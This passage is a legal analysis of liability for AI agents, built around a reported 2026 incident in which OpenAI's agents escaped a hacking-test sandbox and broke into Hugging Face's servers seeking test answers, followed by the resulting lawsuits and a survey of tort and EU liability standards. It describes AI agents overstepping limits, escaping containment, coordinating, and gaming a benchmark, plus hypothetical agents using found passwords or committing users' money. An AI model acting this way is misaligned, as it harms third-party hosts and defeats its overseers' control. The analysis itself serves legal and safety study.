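The court's reasoning is most persuasive when the user names both the task and the site. If a shopper tells an agent to "buy this kettle on Amazon", it is natural to say that she is the one accessing Amazon. If she tells it only to "keep the kitchen stocked", the agent may decide weeks later which shops to enter and when, and she may not know that it has an account with some of them. ZwillGen expects the court's reservation about an operator's control to matter more as agents gain autonomy. The reasoning is hardest to apply when nobody directed the agent to the host, as in the CDAFA claims over OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, because there is no user whom a court could treat as the person gaining access.

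## The Hugging Face intrusion and the suits against OpenAI

In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No user had sent them there, whereas Perplexity's agent had entered Amazon because a shopper asked it to buy something. A nonprofit and the State of California have since sued OpenAI. Hugging Face is not a party to either case.

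### What the test allowed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it ran this one without the filters that stop its public products from helping with high-risk hacking. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

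On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident and described a sandbox with no direct internet access. Its allowlist let an agent do very little besides install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone. It wrote the allowlist without consulting the hosts that would be harmed if it failed.

The agents left this environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

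The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it.

### Who noticed, and when

Published accounts give different dates for the escape. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) dates it to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, dates the first internet access to 8 July. The report also shows that agents had escaped their limits weeks earlier, during other tests and training runs.

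| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of its internal package service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with new restrictions |
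| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Accounts also differ on how long the intrusion lasted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later, fuller timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Some reports round this up to five days. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face.

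noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents did most of their work on a single day, which implies an average of at least one action every ten seconds that day. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to the nonprofit's complaint, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack.

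Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to stop their faulty router. Thirteen hours is long enough for people to respond if someone is watching, but 11 July was a Saturday, and the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

OpenAI took much longer to notice. Its alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and about six days after Hugging Face had stopped them. The alert was about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network, where the agents were still active. OpenAI linked this activity to the intrusion only when its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted the company.

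### The damage

OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its live systems, and downloaded four private collections of its code. They had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets. It still had to repair the flaws, rebuild servers, replace passwords and keys, and bring in outside investigators. Its disclosure gives no figure for the cost.

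Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

The accident also harmed OpenAI, which shut down the research model, delayed training runs and rebuilt part of its research network. As at Knight, the prospect of such harm did not prevent the accident.

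Other developers have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

### The nonprofit's suit

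Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York-based nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated CDAFA, California's computer-access statute, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

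CDAFA lets the owner of a computer or data sue for losses, but LASST owned neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Under this law, a private plaintiff who has lost money or property can ask a court to stop a practice that violates another statute.

LASST also makes an argument about unfairness, claiming that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Externalized harm is also Shavell's reason for imposing liability. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

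The plaintiffs should find it easier to show that OpenAI gained access than Amazon did to show that Perplexity had. The Ninth Circuit decided that the shopper, not Perplexity, was using Amazon's computers. The Hugging Face intrusion involved no shopper, and the agents ran in OpenAI's own test environment. The Ninth Circuit's reading of CDAFA also does not bind California's state courts, which have final authority over the state's statutes.

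#### "The AI did it" as a defence

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself in a suit over harm to the plaintiff by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot argue in its defense that the agents chose to attack Hugging Face and that no person at the company did.

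The section removes one defence, but a defendant may still dispute whether its AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. If the traveller's agent deleted another passenger's booking, its operator could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had told the agent to do so, but the passenger would still have to prove whatever the claim requires, such as carelessness. The part of CDAFA that LASST relies on requires a plaintiff to prove knowledge.

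The section may also be a poor fit for LASST's claim, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff. The agents plainly harmed Hugging Face, but LASST's harm is the time its staff spent responding, and OpenAI could argue that LASST chose to spend that time.

#### What OpenAI knew

In a passage Lotz quotes, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness generally means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

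The best evidence for LASST is the series of warnings before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed them or failed to act on them. By 5 July, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet against its rules and discovered that someone else controlled one of its services. It had also linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym in June. Yet it restarted the tests two days after the shutdown.

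But those warnings were about OpenAI's own network. Staff could know that a sandbox had leaked without knowing that agents were inside Hugging Face, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone at the company knew of the intrusion before 20 July. Wilful blindness is also hard to reconcile with the staff's conduct, which looks more like poor judgement. They investigated the June alert, and in July they repaired the flaws they had found before restarting the tests.

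In May, one OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of those communications. If a court considered only what those leaders knew, a company could reduce its legal risk by failing to pass warnings to its leaders. But a court that combined everything any employee knew would treat a large company as knowing things that no single person had put together.

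#### A victim that does not sue

Hugging Face would have a simpler case. It owns the computers, it did not authorise the agents, and CDAFA lets an owner recover reasonable spending on checking whether an intruder altered anything. Trespass to chattels is narrower, and Intel could not count its technicians' time as damage under it. The cost of rebuilding servers and hiring investigators would probably also exceed the $5,000 loss that the federal CFAA requires.

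LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not doing so. He mentioned "structural reasons" for this. One may be the two companies' ongoing relationship. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and after the incident it gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A lawsuit would also draw more attention to the flaws in Hugging Face's security.

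Cooperation may well be worth more to Hugging Face than damages, but it weakens the deterrent for everyone else. In the earlier worked example, an operator had no reason to buy a worthwhile safety check when hosts traced only one incident in five. The same is true if hosts trace every incident but make the operator pay for only one in five. A signed credential on every request would help hosts trace incidents, but it would not make them sue companies they do business with.

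LASST's own standing depends on diverted staff time. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, campaigners and the public, and that LASST gave three briefings. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California held that diverted staff time is a sufficient loss under the Unfair Competition Law if the organisation spent it pursuing an existing mission and not preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work, so the incident did not divert any staff time.

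In Intel's case, the majority worried that a plaintiff could create the required injury by choosing to respond. That worry applies here too, but less is at stake because the hours only entitle LASST to bring the case, and it is not asking for damages.

A general fear of AI is not enough to sue in federal court. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a case in which a Hawaii resident asked a judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing but allowed the resident to amend most of his claims. LASST has a stronger argument for standing because it can cite a particular intrusion and its own spending.

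### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, also in San Francisco Superior Court. A state attorney general does not have to show a personal loss, so standing is largely not an issue. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. He wants civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

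OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI also said that most of the incidents it has found were low in severity, with little or no impact. News reports up to mid-November mention no ruling in this case or LASST's.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. Blocked roads and polluted rivers are traditional examples. In California the interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order the person responsible to remove the danger.

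California has used this claim before against companies whose products caused widespread harm. In 2017, an appeals court held manufacturers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. They could be liable without knowing which children it would poison. The manufacturers settled two years later for $305m.

If a court followed that approach, Bonta could prove knowledge more easily than LASST, which has to connect OpenAI's knowledge to the access itself. Bonta could instead try to show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The June and July warnings directly support this argument because they showed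 that the environment was failing.

Bonta will find it harder to show an interference with the public. Hugging Face is a private company, and its public models were unharmed. He answers that the attack was one of 80 known incidents involving a "loss of control", and that a future one could threaten any service that uses a computer or the internet. The number means little without knowing how serious the incidents were, and OpenAI says most were minor. A breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents would help Bonta more than many small errors, because it affected public services, though not in California.

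Some courts have also resisted extending public nuisance to lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465m judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its sales of opioid painkillers. But OpenAI was running the agents itself, unlike a company that loses control of a product after selling it. That makes its test environment more like the factory in Calabresi and Melamed's pollution example, whose smoke crosses into a neighbour's property.

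OpenAI could use its point about other laboratories to argue that it was not unusually careless, but the same point supports Bonta's view that the danger extends well beyond one private company.

#### Penalties and evidence

Under the Unfair Competition Law's long-standing cap, a public prosecutor can obtain up to $2,500 for each violation, and the court decides what counts as one. The total depends heavily on that decision:

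| What the court counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident that Bonta alleges | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75m |
| Each recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $44m |

None of these sums depends on how much Hugging Face lost. The money would go to public authorities and, as with Knight's $12m penalty, none would go to the victims. The smallest sum would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size, so an order to change its practices could matter far more than the penalties.

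Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to Johnson, Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Shavell argues that companies know more about their risks than public authorities do, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But plaintiffs need this information too, so a company that kept it private would make both liability and regulation harder to apply.

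### Why a prosecution is unlikely

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. By late September, the FBI had not announced any investigation, according to Tucker. Its director, Kash Patel, had suggested to senators that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models in order to commit crimes.

Criminal liability usually depends on intent, and the CFAA requires intentional access to a computer. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official quoted by Tucker, sees no sign that the companies told their agents to enter anyone else's network. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he expects it to be difficult to attribute that intention to the company. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent instead, because the law does not treat it as a person.

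Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thinks the government could consider charges against a company that tested its agents recklessly. One part of the CFAA covers reckless damage, but only when the defendant entered the computer intentionally. A company that carelessly let its agents escape would not meet that requirement. Section 1714.46 would not support criminal charges either, because it deals with civil claims by people who have suffered harm.

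Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended the intrusion, but the evidence suggests that the company failed to prevent it. The SEC did not have to prove intent in its case against Knight, because the Market Access Rule requires brokers to maintain risk controls. The CFAA has no equivalent requirement for companies that test AI agents.

### Turning liability into rules set in advance

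Both suits were filed after harm had occurred, and both ask the court to control OpenAI's future conduct. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing others to do so. The order would expressly cover AI agents that OpenAI develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Florida went further on 28 September, when its attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. That request is part of a lawsuit that predates the intrusion.

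| Who is asking | Order requested | What OpenAI would need before its agents act |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | No knowing access without authorisation | A way to keep agents out of systems they may not enter |
| California | Changed business practices | Whatever testing and monitoring rules the court sets |
| Florida | No development without independent oversight | Outside supervision |

LASST's order would have more practical effect than CDAFA alone, even though it seems to repeat what the statute already requires. A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, so LASST could ask the judge to punish a later breach without waiting for Hugging Face or any other victim to sue.

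The obvious way for OpenAI to comply would then be to list the few systems that its agents may reach and block all the others. It cannot ask every website for permission, and it cannot rely on an agent's judgement in a test of how well the agent breaks into systems. An order phrased as a ban on unauthorised access would thus lead OpenAI to write a stricter allowlist. Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an injunction will lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

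The word "knowingly" would limit the effect of such an order, because if agents escaped again through a flaw that nobody had noticed, OpenAI could say that it had not knowingly disobeyed. But OpenAI would take a great risk if it let a test continue after an alert like the one on 27 June.

Judges are often reluctant to order a defendant simply to obey the law, because the order does not tell him what he must do differently. A judge who agreed with LASST or California might therefore write something more specific. For example, the order could require OpenAI to:

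- run hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet
- stop a test as soon as an alert shows an agent outside its limits
- obtain an independent review before restarting it

These would be rules rather than standards in Kaplow's sense. The second rule would have required OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym run in June. The third would have delayed the restart on 7 July, although a reviewer might have missed the remaining flaw, as OpenAI did.

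OpenAI has already adopted some strict rules of its own. It reports that on 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and, at first, cut off all outbound network access from the research system that ran its agents' sandboxes. It later removed the internal package service from that system. In its first disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls would slow research. Some agents need to install software or read websites to do legitimate work, so a permanent ban on all outbound access would prevent much of what they are meant to do.

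A court would have to decide how much of that work to give up, even though it knows less about it than OpenAI does. It could ask OpenAI to propose the list and then approve it, but the court would again be relying on the company's understanding of its own agents. It would also have to revise the order as models improved, because a newer model may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one.

An injunction from a San Francisco judge would also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed intrusions by their own models, but they would not have to follow it.

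## Which liability standard fits an agent

The suits against OpenAI seek court orders and civil penalties, so they will not establish what a company must prove to recover its own costs after an agent's intrusion. Legal writers have proposed several standards, some borrowed from rules about dynamite, reservoirs and dogs. These standards can lead to different outcomes on the same facts.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to find the cheapest paper cups. The operator runs the agent on its own servers. The agent finds a password in public code, uses it to enter a wholesaler's customer database and copies 40,000 records to see what other cafés pay. Nobody told it to do this. It changes nothing in the database and damages no hardware, but the wholesaler spends $300,000 on investigators, new passwords and letters to customers.

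A claim for trespass to chattels would probably fail in California, because the wholesaler's computers work as well as before. The computer-access statutes require intentional or knowing access, and nobody at the operator intended this entry or knew about it. The wholesaler would therefore probably sue for negligence instead.

### Negligence without physical damage

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Breach may be easier to prove here. Suppose a filter that stops the agent from using passwords nobody gave it would have cost $3,000 a year and lowered the yearly chance of such an intrusion from 2% to 0.2%. The filter would have reduced expected harm by $5,400 a year, so a court could well find the operator careless for not having it.

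Duty is harder to establish. Under the *economic loss rule*, American courts generally refuse compensation for a purely financial loss unless the claimant had a special relationship with the defendant, such as a contract. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche*, in which a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client, and could not recover the loss from the accountants. If the agent had burned out a server, the wholesaler could have claimed for the server and the losses that followed. Because the agent only copied records, the wholesaler will probably have to pay the $300,000 itself, and the operator has no legal reason to buy the filter.

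The rule exists because financial losses spread. If the wholesaler closed its ordering system for a week to investigate, hundreds of cafés and their suppliers might lose sales. But the rule also treats very different conduct alike. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader's escaped parrot, whose remarks about shares lead a listener to make a bad investment. The trader owes the listener nothing, and under existing doctrine a developer whose agent defrauds someone owes the victim nothing either.

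#### A duty borrowed from other laws

Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. In one of his examples, which is close to the wholesaler's case, an agent repeatedly enters a database and causes no tangible harm, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. A court could take from the CFAA the principle that such an entry is wrongful, and require the claimant to prove only that the developer was careless.

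The wholesaler would then have to show that the entry would have been unlawful if a person had made it, and that the operator failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. If the wholesaler succeeded, the operator would pay the $300,000 and would have good reason to buy the filter.

A broader duty would make too many people liable. A programming teacher, for example, might have to compensate the victims of a former pupil who turned to online fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is more closely connected to the wrong than the teacher is, because it made the agent and its tendencies. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded outsiders. Their loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee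 posed a special risk. The wholesaler would want similar evidence about the agent.

That evidence may be hard to get, since many of the experts who could explain an agent's behaviour have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a claimant who proves a clear malfunction take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The operator could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

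### What an operator has to foresee

The operator might argue that nobody could have predicted that an agent looking for paper cups would use a stranger's password. California's Civil Code allows that argument, although it bars the operator from simply blaming the agent's autonomy.

Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that an agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse because it results from developers' own choices. Developers use complex models, and let them make decisions, because these models perform better than ones people can easily understand. Abungu proposes that when courts decide whether a duty exists, they treat injuries to people from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developer intended) as foreseeable.

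In one of his examples, a hospital agent wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular scheduling error. The developer could still persuade a jury that it had been careful or that the death was too remote from its actions. The change would matter most in states such as New York, where judges examine foreseeability closely before a case reaches a jury. Oregon courts already more or less presume foreseeability at that stage.

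Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury and excludes purely economic loss, arguing that tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. The proposal would therefore help the patient's family but not the wholesaler. He reports that another legal scholar, Maarten Herbosch, holds more generally that an operator can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable.

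On that view, the wholesaler could point to the intrusions that several AI developers disclosed in 2026. Discussing the Hugging Face case, UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that an operator may not have been negligent when the first escape happened, but that each escape makes the next one easier to foresee. However, the economic loss rule bars recovery even when the loss was foreseeable.

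### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay if the debris damages a house, no matter how careful the company was. American law calls blasting an *abnormally dangerous* or *ultrahazardous* activity, because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI poses this kind of risk to digital infrastructure.

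The wholesaler would have to prove that running the agent was such an activity and that it caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting the model and the model's user might be jointly and severally liable, so the wholesaler could collect the whole $300,000 from either. A café owner who wanted cheaper cups could then owe all of it. That risk might stop her from using agents, but she can do very little to make one safer.

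Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not data theft or financial loss, so the wholesaler would need a court to extend it or a state legislature to change it. Ramakrishnan describes two more obstacles. Under the most recent Restatement, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and agents are becoming common. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. That obstacle should matter less here because this operator runs the agent itself.

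Strict liability would lead the operator to buy the filter, but it might also lead it to withdraw features that mainly benefit others. Ramakrishnan considers this a particular problem for general-purpose models, which benefit many people who never pay the developer. A subsidy could correct this in principle, but someone would have to set the right amount for each ability in each situation.

#### When the harm exceeds the operator's assets

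Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a company better incentives than strict liability when an accident could bankrupt it. In one of his examples, a developer with $5bn in assets could cause $200bn of harm, and it can choose among three levels of safety. If each figure in the cost column is the total price of that level, strict liability gives these results:

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected payment | Total cost to the developer |
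|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m |

The developer chooses the basic measures because it can never pay more than $5bn. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, a developer that adopts them owes nothing after an accident. Its total cost is then $50m, less than the $60m with basic measures, so it chooses the advanced ones.

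But negligence does not lead the developer to take the comprehensive measures, which would cost $190m more than the basic ones and prevent $1.8bn more in expected harm. Even if courts required them, the developer would prefer to spend $10m and risk bankruptcy. Negligence loses its advantage once reasonable care costs more than about $60m.

A large operator can easily pay the wholesaler's $300,000, but it would have trouble paying $6bn if the same fault sent its agents into 20,000 similar databases.

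### Water that escapes

In the 1860s, a mill owner named Rylands had a reservoir built over old mine shafts that nobody had filled properly. Water ran through them into a neighbouring mine leased by Fletcher, who sued. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English courts held Rylands liable even though he had not known that the shafts connected the two properties. Under the rule they adopted, anyone who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his own risk.

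The decision came soon after a dam burst killed 238 people. Later judges narrowed the rule. A claimant must now show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not that the way it happened was foreseeable. The courts also now treat the rule as a branch of private nuisance, which protects the use of land. An agent that leaves a server through a network connection is hard to describe as escaping from land, and copying a customer list does not interfere with the wholesaler's use of its warehouse.

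A court could adapt the rule, and UK Human Rights Blog presents a case for doing so, since claimants may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI model. But it describes an extension as unlikely because judges would have little need for a new form of liability. Most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, and trespass to goods may cover the rest.

That prediction is more convincing for physical harm than for the wholesaler's bill, because English negligence law also restricts recovery for purely economic loss. Trespass to goods is uncertain too, because no English court has yet decided whether an operator is liable when its agent enters a database without anyone intending it. In a 2026 case, the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but that infection was deliberate.

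If a court did extend *Rylands*, the wholesaler would have to prove an escape and a foreseeable type of harm. If it proved both, the operator would pay damages and so would have reason to strengthen its sandbox. A rule about escapes would be less useful when the operator had deliberately connected the agent to the internet, as with the café owner's agent.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Animals, like agents, can do harm that no person chose. In most American states, someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, even if they guarded it carefully. A dog's owner is liable without proof of carelessness if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous, and many states have stricter statutes for bites.

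The dog rule would require the wholesaler to prove that the operator knew the agent tended to enter other people's systems. Copies of the same AI model share most of their tendencies, so one recorded intrusion could put the operator on notice about every copy, whereas an owner learns about one dog at a time. The operator would then have a strong incentive to correct the fault or withdraw the model, but also a reason not to look for such faults. Ramakrishnan thinks tort liability generally discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He considers this especially serious for advanced AI because the public depends on developers to discover those risks.

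Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock and two colleagues have developed a "canine" framework, which Weinstock explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. It classifies agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | *Pomeranian*: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | *Fox*: a coding agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its work |
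| More dangerous | *Pit bull*: a military AI system | *Wolf*: an agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

In Weinstock's classification, the wholesaler's intruder is a pit bull if the wholesaler can trace it to a keeper and a wolf otherwise. The classification helps identify whom to sue, but it does not settle what the claimant must prove. Unlike the wolf in animal law, whose keeper faces the strictest liability, Weinstock's wolf has no keeper, so the wholesaler would bear the loss.

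Weinstock suggests that hosts could prevent some of these losses by refusing agents that lack a digital "collar" identifying their owner. A bank could require one at login, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also raises the possibility of giving AI some form of legal status so that people can sue it. Suing the agent would do little for the wholesaler, though, unless the agent had $300,000 to pay.

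### Where the agent left its task

The user and the operator may each blame the other. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing responsibility by finding the point at which an agent left its assigned task. A court would read the log of the agent's actions and ask four questions:

- Did a person set a goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
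- If the act was irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders, did the agent get confirmation first?

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He could not afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The man's liability would depend on whether he had controlled or approved that means, while the operator could be liable for failing to set a spending cap or require confirmation.

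If the log shows that the agent entered the wholesaler's database to compare cup prices, the same analysis applies. The café owner would probably owe nothing, and the wholesaler would try to show that the operator should have blocked the use of found passwords. If the agent instead began collecting customer records for no reason connected with cups, Yao would call this *autonomous drift*. Yao compares it to an employee's "frolic", which means leaving work to pursue personal business. An employer is not normally liable for a frolic, but because the agent cannot pay, Yao would make its developer strictly liable for a defective design.

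This works well for deciding between the café owner and the operator. It works less well for the wholesaler, whose bill is the same in both cases but whose claim becomes easier if the agent's actions had nothing to do with cups. Strict liability might not help, because American product liability law usually excludes purely economic loss too. Strict liability also applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed, so, as Ramakrishnan points out, it misses harm from models that a developer uses internally. OpenAI was using its models this way when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

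Yao's approach would lead operators to ask for confirmation before risky acts and to keep good logs. Since the operator usually controls the log, Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design, and even require the operator to prove that it is not liable.

### The European directives

The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, but the wholesaler could not use them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists AI systems and online software among the products covered, but not free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

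A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned.

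The wholesaler's claim fails for several reasons:

- The directive compensates individual people, not companies.
- European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law, limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption" of data. The agent only copied the records.
- Lost data counts only if people do not use it for professional purposes, and these were business records.

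If the agent had instead wiped the café owner's family photographs, she could have claimed for them. Her claim might fail, though, if she had also used them to advertise the café. The European Commission's original wording, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, excluded only data used "exclusively" for professional purposes, but the final text dropped the word "exclusively".

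Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money they lose, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Operators therefore have a reason to prevent injuries and the loss of personal files, but no new reason to protect business databases. The wholesaler would have to rely on the ordinary liability law of its member state. British law is narrower still, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not treat software as a product.

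A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the wholesaler. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease the burden of proof for other kinds of harm from AI, including harm to businesses. The wholesaler would still have had to show fault, but in some cases a court could have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Recent accidents involving agents have renewed interest in the idea. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. The debate now includes harm during testing, before a company has put a product on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported on 26 October that lawmakers were split over bringing back AI liability rules.

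### Insurance for operators who cannot pay

All of these standards depend on the operator having $300,000. If it has only $50,000, a 2% yearly chance of an intrusion costs it $1,000 a year in expected payments. The $3,000 filter would reduce that by $900, so the operator would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance could change this. An insurer liable for the full $300,000 would expect to pay $6,000 a year without the filter and $600 with it. If the insurer reduced the premium by the difference, an operator who spent $3,000 on the filter would save $5,400 in premiums. Yao suggests that insurers could use agents' logs and safeguards to set premiums. If the insurer charged every operator the same, the filter would save the operator nothing.

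Insurers can predict losses from many unrelated accidents, but agents built on the same model may fail together. If 1,000 operators each have an independent 2% annual chance of an intrusion, their insurers can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $6m. A fault in a model they all use could produce 1,000 claims in a week, costing $300m.

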